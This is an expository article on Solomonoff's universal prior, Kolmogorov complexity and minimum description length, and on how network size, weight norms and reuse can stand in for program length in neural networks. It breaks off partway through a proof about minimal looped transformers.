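# Applying Solomonoff's universal prior to neural networks: size, symmetry and reuse as measures of simplicity

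## The universal prior, program length and neural networks

Solomonoff's universal prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to hypotheses before any data are seen. Each hypothesis is a computer program that generates data, and a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. It formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

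A neural network is an arrangement of simple units whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Large networks often predict well on data outside their training set, even when they have enough adjustable numbers to memorise the training set. One possible explanation is a built-in preference for simple functions, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, observes that Solomonoff's theory has regained some visibility for this reason. But a network has no program length, so applying the universal prior to networks requires a substitute, such as the length of the shortest part-by-part description of the network, or how much of the network repeats.

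### Machines and programs

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a minimal mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Given enough tape and time, it can carry out any step-by-step calculation that a modern computer can. The monotone machine is the convenient variety for prediction. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give it a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and some work tapes for intermediate calculations. The heads on the input and output tapes move only from left to right. The machine therefore can't change what it has already written on the output tape, so the output resembles a history that unfolds one observation at a time.

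A universal machine can imitate every other machine. Given a description of a machine $T$, written $\langle T\rangle$, followed by an input for $T$, it prints exactly what $T$ would print on that input. A general-purpose programming language does the same job in practice. The reference machine, $U$, is the universal machine chosen for measuring program lengths.

To imitate $T$, $U$ must detect where $\langle T\rangle$ stops and the input of $T$ begins, but a tape of zeros and ones has no spare symbol for "end". A self-delimiting program solves this by encoding where it ends, so that no valid program is a prefix of another. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a simple way to build one. The program starts with a run of ones, one for each binary digit of the description's length, followed by a zero, the length in binary, and the description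 itself. A description of 1,000 bits then takes ten ones and a zero, the ten binary digits of 1,000, and the 1,000 bits themselves, for a total of 1,021 bits. The overhead grows only with the logarithm of the description's length.

With self-delimiting programs, we can also turn lengths into probabilities. If each bit on the input tape is set by a fair coin flip, the probability that the tape starts with a given program $p$, of length $|p|$ bits, is $2^{-|p|}$. Since no program is the start of another, the tape can start with at most one program, so these probabilities add up to at most one.

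### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the reference machine print $x$ and halt. Similarly, the complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$. The measure is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who said he reached similar conclusions in 1963–64, before he knew of Solomonoff's work (quoted in Vitányi, 2020, *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*).

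Where $K$ looks only at the shortest program, the universal prior adds up all of them:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

The star means that the output begins with $x$ and may continue. The sum runs over minimal programs, those that $U$ has read exactly to the end when it prints the last bit of $x$, so no program is counted again with extra bits appended. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* gives an equivalent interpretation of $M(x)$ as the probability that the output of $U$ starts with $x$ when coin flips fill the input tape. Given the observations $x$, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Because some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is a little less than $M(x)$, and $M$ is therefore called a semimeasure.

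The universal prior can give very different weights to strings of the same length. For example, consider two strings of 1,000 bits, one that alternates 0101…01 and one that records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A program for the alternating string only has to print 01 forever. It does not have to contain the number 1,000, because $M$ counts every program whose output begins with the string. If this program takes 100 bits on the reference machine (the real figure depends on the machine), it contributes $2^{-100}$ by itself. The alternating string therefore has at least that much weight, and so would a string of a million alternating bits.

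The coin flips almost certainly have no such program. The weights of all $2^{1000}$ strings of that length add up to at most one, so their average is at most $2^{-1000}$. At most one string in 1,024 can have a weight 1,024 times that average or more, so the coin flips have a weight below $2^{-990}$ with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. The ratio between the two strings' weights is then more than $2^{890}$, or about $10^{268}$.

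There are fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, and each prints at most one string. So, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states, at least a fraction $1-2^{-c}$ of all $n$-bit strings have a complexity of $n-c$ or more. With $c=10$, about 99.9 per cent of the 1,000-bit strings have $K$ of at least 990. The alternating string has a complexity of little more than 100, because its program needs only 20 or so extra bits to specify when to stop.

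Leonid Levin's coding theorem addresses the gap between $M$ and $2^{-K}$ for finite strings. Let $m(x)$ be the total weight of the programs that print exactly $x$ and halt. Then $K(x) = -\log_2 m(x)$ up to a constant, so a string with a great many long programs must also have a short one. Lang doubts that this holds for functions, because the proof relies on a search that keeps finding more programs for $x$, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs agree on infinitely many inputs. If Lang is right, a random program could be likely to compute a function that has no short description. This matters for networks because they compute functions.

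### Dominance and the choice of machine

The prior earns the name "universal" through dominance. For every computable probability distribution $\rho$ over sequences, and every string $x$,

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x)$$

up to a constant factor that does not depend on $x$. The reason lies in the random input tape. Some tapes happen to begin with a program that draws samples from $\rho$, and $U$ then converts the remaining coin flips into a sample. A tape begins that way with a probability of about $2^{-K(\rho)}$ or more, and once it has, the output starts with $x$ with probability $\rho(x)$.

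Dominance limits how much worse $M$ can predict than $\rho$. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster loses $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to each bit that came, so its total loss on $x$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to the whole string. By the inequality above, $M$ loses at most $K(\rho)$ bits more than $\rho$, plus a constant. Sterkenburg derives the same kind of bound for any weighted mixture of forecasters. The mixture's loss exceeds that of any member by at most $-\log$ of that member's initial weight. If a 500-bit program describes the best available forecaster, $M$ loses at most about 500 bits more than that forecaster in total, whether the sequence runs to a thousand bits or a billion.

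By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. $U$ can run any program written for $V$ if the program is preceded by an interpreter for $V$. The interpreter has some fixed length $c$, so $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$ for every string $x$, and the same argument works in the other direction with another constant. In the example above, an interpreter of 200 bits would lower the floor for the alternating string from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-300}$, which is still $2^{690}$ times the ceiling for typical coin flips. For short strings the constant can outweigh everything else, and critics object that this leaves the choice of machine arbitrary.

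The theorem requires a machine that can simulate any other machine by adding a fixed prefix to that machine's programs. Vitányi calls such machines optimal and gives an example to show that universality alone is not enough. The example is a machine that accepts only programs of the form $qq$ and runs each as $U$ would run $q$. It can compute everything that $U$ can, but it doubles every complexity, so no constant bounds the difference between its complexities and those of $U$.

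### Why only upper bounds are available

Every string has a definite complexity, but no algorithm computes it. We can't find it by running all programs up to a certain length and keeping the shortest one that prints $x$, because some of those programs never halt, and Turing proved that no general test can identify them.

*Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) also uses a short proof by contradiction, modelled on Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that no short phrase can name", to show that $K$ cannot be computed. Suppose a program could compute $K$. Then a slightly larger program could go through the whole numbers in order and return the first one with a complexity of at least $2n$. This program needs only $c$ bits of fixed code and at most $n$ bits to store $n$. A number of complexity at least $2n$ would then have a description of at most $n+c$ bits, which is impossible when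 $n$ exceeds $c$.

The universal prior is uncomputable for a related reason. Sterkenburg presents a simple form of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Suppose a computable forecaster could eventually learn every computable sequence. We could then construct a sequence by running the forecaster at each step and writing down a bit to which it assigns probability at most 1/2. This sequence is computable because the forecaster is, but the forecaster never learns it, since its log loss is at least one bit at every step. A universal forecaster therefore cannot be computable. $M$ avoids the contradiction only because algorithms can approximate its values from below but cannot determine them.

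$K$ can be approximated from above. If $x$ has an explicit description under a computable code, the length of the description plus the length of the decoder is an upper bound on $K(x)$. Longer searches can tighten the bound. Vitányi describes a general procedure that runs every program of up to roughly the length of $x$ for $t$ steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. As $t$ grows, the recorded length falls to $K(x)$, but nobody can tell when it has reached it, and for any fixed $t$ it remains too high for infinitely many strings.

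According to a theorem in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), if a computable function never exceeds $K$ on a computable set of strings, then that function is bounded. A procedure can correctly give a lower bound of five bits for every string above some size, but its lower bounds cannot keep rising as the strings become more complex. The counting argument proves that nearly all long strings are close to incompressible, but no general method can confirm this for one string after another.

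An ordinary file compressor can't shorten the binary digits of $\pi$, though a short program can print as many of them as one likes. Vitányi accepts compressed size as an estimate of $K$ only on the assumption that natural data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor finds, and few hidden ones like that of $\pi$. He is more critical of a popular alternative, which runs many small Turing machines, counts how often each string is output, and uses the coding theorem to convert that frequency into a complexity. The complexities being estimated are below about 20 bits, while he puts the constant in the theorem far above 100.

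A measure of simplicity for neural networks is like a compressor. If it comes with a decoder, it gives a valid upper bound on complexity. The tightness of that bound depends on which regularities the code can exploit, and there is no way to prove that it exploits them all.

### Two-part codes

Data usually contain both pattern and noise, and a two-part code describes them separately: first a model, then the data given the model. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain it as a message from Alice to Bob. Both hold the inputs $X$, such as a set of pictures, and Alice wants to send the labels $Y$. She sends a hypothesis $h$, then the labels in a code built on the probabilities that $h$ assigns to them. The total length is

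$$L(h) = -\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

where $\alpha$ is a prior over hypotheses on which the two agreed beforehand. Choosing the $h$ with the smallest total is the minimum description length (MDL) principle.

Suppose a message encodes a series of coin tosses. Its first bit indicates whether the coin is fair and, if it is not, ten more bits give its bias. For 1,000 tosses with 900 heads, the fair-coin hypothesis needs 1 + 1,000 bits. A bias of 0.9 takes 11 bits to state but reduces the encoding of the tosses to about 469 bits, for a total of about 480. If there are 510 heads instead, stating a bias of 0.51 saves less than one bit on the tosses and takes ten extra bits, so the fair-coin hypothesis gives the shorter message. A more complex model is preferred only when it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model description, which protects against fitting noise.

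By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior times the probability it assigned to the data. The total $L(h)$ is $-\log_2$ of that product, so the hypothesis with the shortest message is also the most probable one, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The two-part code uses only that hypothesis, while the universal prior keeps every hypothesis and averages their predictions.

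The total code length depends on $\alpha$, which Alice and Bob are free to choose. Shaw and colleagues show that if the hypotheses cover every computable function $f$, and each is encoded in $K(f)$ bits up to a constant, then no other two-part code gives a total shorter by more than a constant, whatever the data. They call such codes universal. The exact minimum of the total under a universal code is also uncomputable.

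### Neural networks

A neural network consists of neurons, units that each compute one number from several others. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Training adjusts the weights and offsets, usually in many small steps that each reduce the network's error on examples. The weights and offsets are in principle real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision.

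Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the exclusive or of two bits $a$ and $b$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

This little network has seven nonzero numbers: four weights into the neurons, one offset of $-1$, and two weights on the way out.

In a feedforward network the signal passes through each layer once, so the number of layers fixes the number of steps in the calculation. A looped network sends the signal through the same layers repeatedly. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) uses a looped version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. After each pass the network gains one position of working memory, and two special neurons determine whether it emits a symbol and whether it stops. With unlimited memory, a looped transformer can in principle imitate every Turing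 machine, which no network with bounded depth or memory can do.

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of bits, say 1,000 of them, has an odd number of ones. A feedforward network can chain 999 copies of the exclusive-or block, each of which combines the running result with the next bit. If every block can read its bit straight from the input, the chain needs 6,993 nonzero numbers. A looped network can store one block and apply it 999 times, which takes seven numbers for the block and a few more for the wiring that fetches the next bit. The same looped network also works for a string of 2,000 bits, for which the feedforward chain is too short.

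Let $\theta$ be the list of all a network's weights and offsets. For a fixed arrangement of neurons, each $\theta$ makes the network compute a function $f_\theta$, and the parameter-function map takes $\theta$ to $f_\theta$. Many settings of $\theta$ give the same function. In the exclusive-or network, for example, one can swap the two neurons along with their weights, or double everything that goes into a neuron and halve the weight that comes out, without changing the output for any input. The complexity that corresponds to program length is therefore $K(f_\theta)$, which is a property of the function, while an engineer has just one of the many $\theta$ that produce that function. Nobody can compute $K(f_\theta)$, so in practice one has to choose something else to count.

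Direct simplicity (a descriptive label, not an established technical term) is how little it takes to describe a network part by part. It can be measured in neurons, nonzero weights, weight size or bits. Measured by the number of nonzero numbers, the chained parity network is 999 times as complex as a single exclusive-or block.

Symmetry and reuse measure how much of a network repeats. A subnetwork used in several places or at several times needs to be described only once. A symmetry is a change, such as a swap or a shift, that leaves the function the same or alters it in a fixed way. By this measure, the description of the chained parity network is little longer than the description of one block plus the instruction to repeat it 999 times.

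## Why program length does not carry over to networks

### All weight settings have the same length

In a network with a million weights stored in 16 bits each, any setting $\theta$ of the weights is a string of 16 million bits. A setting that makes the network output "no" for every input is exactly as long as one that makes it recognise handwriting. If the prior gave each setting a probability of $2^{-\text{length}}$, all settings would therefore be equally probable.

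Some critics conclude that the universal prior has no bearing on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Training adjusts the numbers in one arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time stay the same, whereas the universal prior compares programs of different lengths. Related priors that penalise long running times or large circuits have the same problem. Defenders answer that one can easily restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size. The critics question whether a prior on length can still favour one program over another when all have the same length.

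The coin-flip interpretation of the universal prior suggests an answer. Take all strings of exactly $L$ bits, give each the weight $2^{-L}$, and feed them to the reference machine. On every string that starts with a self-delimiting program $p$, the machine runs $p$ and never reads the rest. There are $2^{L-|p|}$ such strings, and their combined weight is

$$2^{L-|p|}\cdot 2^{-L} = 2^{-|p|}$$

If the strings are $L=1000$ bits long, a 100-bit program takes up $2^{900}$ of the $2^{1000}$ strings, and a 200-bit program takes up only $2^{800}$. Weighting all strings of length $L$ equally therefore gives every program that fits into $L$ bits the same weight as the universal prior does.

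Short programs have an advantage here because they leave many bits unread. Weights that don't affect a network's output could serve the same purpose, so the equal length of all settings does not rule out the analogy. But one has to measure the share of settings that compute a given function instead of the length of $\theta$. The critics' point about running time still holds, because a short program, unlike a feedforward network, can run for any length of time.

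### Is a network already a program?

Because computers store weights with limited precision, a list of weights is itself a program for the reference machine, once one adds a description of the architecture and a short interpreter. For the network above,

$$K(f_\theta) \le 16{,}000{,}000 + c$$

where $c$ covers the architecture and the interpreter. On this view it is a mistake to contrast networks with programs, or to credit training with finding short ones. Training selects among programs of a single length, and if the result is simple, the simplicity belongs to the function.

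How well a network predicts new cases also depends only on its function. For example, one network might add numbers on a clock face by storing the whole addition table, and another by combining sines and cosines. If both give the same answer for every pair, they generalise equally well.

Other researchers argue for a middle layer between weights and function, which they call the effective program. They compare a network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of logic blocks that an engineer configures for a particular task. All configuration files for one chip have the same length, but one may set up a simple counter and leave most blocks idle, while another sets up an entire processor. Similarly, a network with dead neurons or redundant parts may carry out a much shorter calculation than one would expect from its number of weights.

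They base their argument for the middle layer on how training works. $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, out of all possible programs, most of which training never encounters. Each training step uses only the current setting of the weights and its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Two settings can compute the same function but have different gradients.

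Two networks that compute the same function can compute different functions after the same training step, even if each has only one neuron. A neuron with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $v$ computes $v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$. The settings $w=1, v=1$ and $w=2, v=0.5$ give the same output for every $x$. One gradient step on the example $x=1$ with target 2, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.1, moves the first setting to $w=1.1, v=1.1$, which outputs 1.21 on that example. The same training step moves the second setting to $w=2.05, v=0.7$, which outputs 1.435.

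So a complete account of training needs more than the learned function. But the example gives no length for the effective program, and proponents of the idea concede that it still lacks a precise definition. They also accept that any claim about generalisation is ultimately a claim about the learned function.

A compromise is to assign each function the probability that the network computes it when its weights are random, by analogy with random bits on the input tape. Proponents of effective programs think this prior may explain most of what networks learn, but they doubt that it explains everything because of pseudorandom functions, which look random although a short program generates them. An engineer could write such a function into the weights by hand, so it has some probability under the prior, but gradient training practically never finds it.

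### Repetition without loops

A program that copies its input to its output can read a bit, write it, and repeat until the input ends, so it is the same length for strings of ten bits and strings of a million. A feedforward network has no loops, so to compute this function, the identity, it needs a separate path from each input to the matching output.

For strings of 1,000 bits, the simplest network that copies its input has one layer with a million possible connections. A thousand of them have weight one and the others have weight zero. A list that names the source of each output takes about ten bits per output, or 10,000 bits in total. The network contains a thousand separate instances of the rule "output $n$ equals input $n$", but does not contain the rule as a single item.

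Because the instances are separate, a fully connected network has to learn each one from its own evidence. Suppose the strings are binary numbers and all the training examples are odd. The last input is then always 1, and a connection from an input that is always 1 behaves exactly like an offset. "Copy the last bit" and "always output 1" both fit every example, so the examples don't favor the rule that also works for even numbers.

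Training only on even numbers is no better. The last input is then always 0, and because the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, training never changes the weights on that input from their random starting values. The same happens to the weights on the leading bits if every training number is below some limit, and the network then fails on larger numbers. Recognising palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, causes similar trouble because it also depends on one rule about positions.

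In an ordinary programming language, "copy every bit" is shorter than "copy every bit except the last, then write 1". A universal prior based on that language would therefore favour the identity even if all the examples were odd. A preference for smooth functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, does not explain the network's failure either, because the identity is about as smooth as a function can be.

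A small network, like a small compressed file, implies low Kolmogorov complexity $K$, but a function with low $K$ can still need a large network. For example, the feedforward network for the identity function grows with the input, while the program stays the same length.

The best reply is that the limitation comes from the architecture, which engineers can change. Much research on architectures finds compact ways to represent functions that earlier networks could represent only piece by piece. The neural arithmetic logic unit, for example, makes arithmetic relations easier to learn, and looped networks can repeat the same computation. A stack of layers can also replace any loop with a known maximum number of steps, as in the chained parity network. The thousand nonzero weights needed for the identity are few by present standards. The amount of data needed is a bigger problem, because an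 example that shows what to do with one bit gives no information about the others.

### The choice of reference machine

The comparison between copying programs assumed an ordinary programming language. For small functions, this assumption can determine the whole ranking. A Boolean function of seven bits gives a yes or no for each of 128 inputs, so its table of values takes only 128 bits. Every such function can be computed by a program that contains this table, so none can be much more complex than 128 bits. An interpreter for one programming language written in another can easily be longer than 128 bits. The invariance theorem therefore allows two reference machines to give completely different rankings of these functions by simplicity.

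We can easily build a machine that gives any one of these tables, however irregular, a very short program. Let $g$ be the table and let $U$ be an ordinary reference machine. Define a new machine $V$ that prints $g$ when its program is the single bit 0, and that runs a program of the form $1p$ as $U$ would run $p$. $V$ can do everything that $U$ can, with one bit added to each program. But on $V$ the table $g$ has a complexity of 1 and at least half of all the prior weight.

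*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) examines the usual defence that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two universal priors dominate each other up to a constant factor, so by a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics, their largest disagreement about any future event shrinks to zero with probability one. But the universal prior is uncomputable, so a practical forecaster needs a computable approximation to it. Neth argues that different approximations do not always converge, so a defender cannot appeal to both convergence and computability.

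Convergence would not help much for the seven-bit functions anyway. After 64 observations, predictions for the other half of the table may still depend heavily on the prior, and after all 128 there is nothing left to predict.

Sterkenburg makes a more general criticism. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives probable items short descriptions, so every predictor has a simplicity bias under some code. Saying that a learning method prefers simple functions therefore means very little until someone specifies the code. Sterkenburg raises this against experiments that sample random networks and use a file compressor as a proxy for $K$.

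He also argues that calling a method an approximation of the universal prior is uninformative. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine that emulates only that method within given limits on program length and running time. The method then approximates the universal prior relative to that machine and those limits. In his view, the prior's real merit is dominance, which makes it reliable for every computable source of data, and no computable approximation keeps that reliability. He therefore thinks that the theory gives no guidance on which approximation to choose, and that researchers should instead work out what bias a network has and which kinds of data that bias suits.

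Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) accept much of this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They agree that any prior can be described as a simplicity bias, and they cite a proof that universal priors can be distributed arbitrarily over sequences of any one finite length. But they show that every learner needs some bias, using the example of a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. Suppose that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, with equal numbers for each of the 19 possible values of $f(0)$.

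Most people would guess $f(x)=x$. But the cubic $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the data equally well and gives $f(0)=9$ instead of 0. Each function belongs to a simple family of 361 functions, so family size gives no reason to prefer either. Past experience can't justify the choice either, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is the same kind of learning problem.

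Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can obtain it with a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. They formalize this by giving the reference machine a second input tape, $q$, which contains all the information the observer already has. $M^q$ is the universal prior of this extended machine. If the observer has a more suitable programming language, that language's interpreter is in $q$, and a program needs only a short pointer to it.

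They then compare $M^q$ with an arbitrary rival, a predictor $\mu_p$ whose code is $p$. Writing $L$ for total logarithmic loss, they prove that

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x) \le \log_2\frac{M^{p\oplus q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c$$

where $p\oplus q$ means that the machine can consult both strings and $c$ depends only on $U$. The logarithm on the right is the number of bits of information that $p$ contains about the data $x$ beyond what is already in $q$. A predictor can therefore do much better than $M^q$ only if its code includes information about the data that the observer lacked, such as next year's sports results.

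A second theorem rules out inventing such code. A design process that uses $r$ bits of new instructions and any amount of randomness produces, on average, at most about $r$ bits of extra information about the data. Together, the theorems guarantee that no method within the observer's reach will predict much better than $M^q$, but not that $M^q$ will predict well.

This answers the question of which machine to use, and why, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of small functions. A forecaster who assigns probability 1/2 to every entry of a 128-bit table loses exactly 128 bits, so the bound is vacuous if $c$ is larger than that. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that one can choose $U$ to keep the constants small and put everything specific to an observer into $q$. They also acknowledge that, for a finite $q$, one can build the tape into another universal machine, which turns their method back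 into the classical universal prior with a particular reference machine.

$M^q$ also remains uncomputable, and the theorem covers only logarithmic loss. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, there is a sequence on which a guesser based on $M^q$ gets every bit wrong, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

None of this establishes that a network has a bias like that of $M^q$. Ebtekar and colleagues see some evidence that modern systems roughly approximate it, but they call for research into how far networks have such a bias before training. One reason for doubt is that architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) both affect how well networks generalise. Neither should matter much if a universal preference for short programs fully explained generalisation, unless the datasets are so small that the constants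 dominate. At a minimum, a claim that networks favour simple functions needs a measure of simplicity that the researcher chose before looking at the results.

### From programs to circuits trained by gradients

Even with an agreed machine, there are far too many programs to search, and a time limit only removes the problem of programs that never halt. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a scheme that runs all programs in parallel and gives each program prefix of $n$ bits a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the computing time. It can compete with any predictor that is both fast and short, but the slowdown is exponential in the predictor's length. For a 100-bit predictor, the factor is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Searching by small improvements is not possible either, because changing a few bits of a program rarely produces one that behaves similarly.

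To make the search manageable, one can first try replacing programs with logic circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a simple function of a few bits. Circuits can express most problems of interest naturally, and a circuit without feedback always finishes, though imitating a Turing machine with circuits takes some overhead for memory cells. The space of circuits is still discrete and enormous. With seven inputs and twenty two-input gates, there are more than $10^{60}$ ways to choose and connect the gates.

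The next change makes the circuits continuous. Signals become real numbers, and a gate may compute any suitable function of them, such as a weighted sum mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Connections can now vary in strength, and strengthening one slightly changes the circuit's behaviour only slightly.

We can then calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the final output by working backwards from the output gate through the gates that feed it. This gives the gradient, and gradient descent changes every connection a little in the direction that reduces the error. These steps produce a neural network with its standard training method, which is why some enthusiasts describe networks as runnable approximations to Solomonoff's theory.

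The derivation through circuits explains why gradient training is so much faster than a search through programs, but it loses several features of the universal prior. Moving to circuits removes loops, unless one adds memory. The preference for short descriptions disappears when the circuit's size is fixed. Gradient descent also returns one network, whereas the universal prior averages the predictions of all programs that fit the data. Partial remedies for this include dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training and has an effect somewhat like averaging many networks. Some enthusiasts assume that any learning method that works must approximate Solomonoff's. This assumption already implies that successful networks do so, and the derivation through circuits adds nothing to the argument, much as Sterkenburg would predict.

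A further objection is that the search stays hard even after these changes, because training that could always find the best network of a given size could also find the smallest circuit for a function, which is an NP-hard problem. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for solving one.

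The Minimum Circuit Size Problem is to decide, given the complete truth table of a Boolean function and a number $s$, whether a circuit of size at most $s$ computes the function. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it on every row of the table. When *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proved a weaker hardness result, it was not known whether the problem is NP-hard.

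According to *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025), theorists still expect the problem to be hard, but there is an obstacle to proving it. If the size limit grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of inputs, very few tables have a small enough circuit. A problem with so few positive cases cannot be NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most theorists believe that this hierarchy of complexity classes is infinite, which would rule out a collapse.

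Learning from examples is closer to a variant in which some rows of the table are missing and the circuit may give any output for them. The result for this variant is stronger. Glinskih and Riazanov (2024), in *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard*, report that Hirahara proved the variant NP-hard in 2022, using reductions that involve random choices. They also prove that finding the size of the smallest branching program that fits a partial table takes more than polynomial time if the exponential time hypothesis is true. A branching program is a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time, and the hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how long it takes to test whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

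Practitioners reply that training works well anyway. Large networks have many more weights than they need, and training slows down mostly at saddle points, where the error can still fall in some direction. Random restarts would eventually find the best solution, as would trying every setting, but both could take longer than the age of the universe. For most purposes, a good solution found with a reasonable amount of computation is enough.

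This reply is fair for prediction, because hardness theorems concern the worst case and the exact minimum, but it does not justify the analogy with shortest programs. Ordinary training reduces the error of a network whose size the engineer has already chosen. It does not favor a solution that could fit into a much smaller circuit unless the engineer adds a penalty for size or small solutions happen to be easier for gradient descent to reach.

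## Direct simplicity: counting connections and weight sizes

A penalty for size can use any of four common measures of a network's size: the number of neurons, the number of nonzero weights, the weight norm (which adds up the sizes of the weights), or the number of bits in a written description of the network.

### What each count leaves out

The neuron count is the coarsest measure of simplicity because it ignores both connections and weights. A layer of 1,000 neurons that receives signals from 1,000 others can have a handful of connections or a million. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, the layer has $3^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, all with the same neuron count, and specifying one takes about 1.58 million bits.

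The number of nonzero weights distinguishes sparse settings from dense ones, but a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.7316 count equally, although the second takes more digits to write down. The number also doesn't include the information needed to specify where the connections are. Specifying one of a million possible connections takes about 20 bits, more than the 16 bits a computer might use for the weight itself.

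The weight norm is

$$\|\theta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\theta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

usually with $p=2$. It matters in practice because of weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and acts much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Musat recounts that some researchers tried around 1990 to improve generalisation by reducing the number of weights, but that penalties on weight size turned out to work better. The norm takes no account of digits, however. A weight between 0 and 1 adds less than 1 to the sum, but if it can be any real number, its digits could encode a whole library.

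The norm also depends on the particular weights, not only on the function they compute. The one-neuron networks with $w=1, v=1$ and $w=2, v=0.5$ compute the same function, but their squared weights add up to 2 and 4.25. Measuring the function itself requires taking the smallest norm among all settings that compute it. The other counts must be minimized in the same way, because adding idle neurons to a network can raise them without changing the function.

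A bit count can cover both the values and the positions of the weights, but it depends on the code. Suppose only 1,000 of a network's million 16-bit weights are nonzero. Listing every weight takes 16 million bits, while listing only the nonzero ones, with 20 bits for each position and 16 for each value, takes 36,000. Both lengths are upper bounds on $K(f_\theta)$, up to a constant.

None of the four measures depends on whether the connections follow a pattern. The layer that copies 1,000 bits and a layer that outputs the same bits in a scrambled order each have 1,000 connections of weight one, so they have the same number of neurons, the same number of nonzero weights, the same norm, and equally long lists of connections. The copying layer has a very short program, but most scrambled orders have no description shorter than about 8,500 bits, because there are $1000!$, or roughly $2^{8529}$,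 possible orders.

Direct counts may still work as a substitute for program length, because the example considers only one network for each function, and many networks can compute the same function. If the architecture has loops, one of these networks may store a short program in its weights and run it.

### The smallest looped network

Musat's theorem is about looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$ and lie between fixed limits $-M$ and $M$. They can have any number of neurons and attention heads, the parts that copy information between positions. Inputs and outputs are strings over a fixed finite alphabet. The fixed step prevents a weight from holding unlimited information in its digits. It is also realistic, since some large language models use only the weights −1, 0 and 1.

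It is convenient to measure the norm in units of the smallest nonzero weight:

$$s(\theta) = \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} = \sum_i \left|\frac{\theta_i}{\delta}\right|^p$$

Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to $s$, and a weight of $\pm\delta$ adds exactly 1. So $s$ is at least the number of nonzero weights.

The theorem states that, for every $p\ge 1$,

$$\min_{F_\theta = f} s(\theta) \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

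where $F_\theta$ is the function that the looped transformer computes. The minimum is over all architectures of this type and all their weights. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. The function $f$ must be computable and must give an output for every input. The choice of reference machine makes no difference in the limit.

The proof has two halves, one that turns a network into a program and one that turns a program into a network.

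**From a network to a program.** Suppose a network has $N$ nonzero weights. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero always outputs zero, so deleting it doesn't change the function. That leaves at most about $N$ neurons, so each weight matrix has at most about $N$ rows and columns.

The simplest way to record a nonzero weight is to give its row, its column and its value. The row and the column take $\log_2 N$ bits each, or $2\log_2 N$ in total. It is cheaper to go through the matrix row by row. One can record how many nonzero weights each row has by writing a one for each of them and a zero at the end of the row, which takes at most about $2N$ bits for the whole matrix. After that, each weight needs only its column, at $\log_2 N$ bits. The value takes a fixed number of bits, because only a fixed number of values exist. With a simulator of constant length added, the program satisfies

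$$K(f) \le N\log_2 N + O(N)$$

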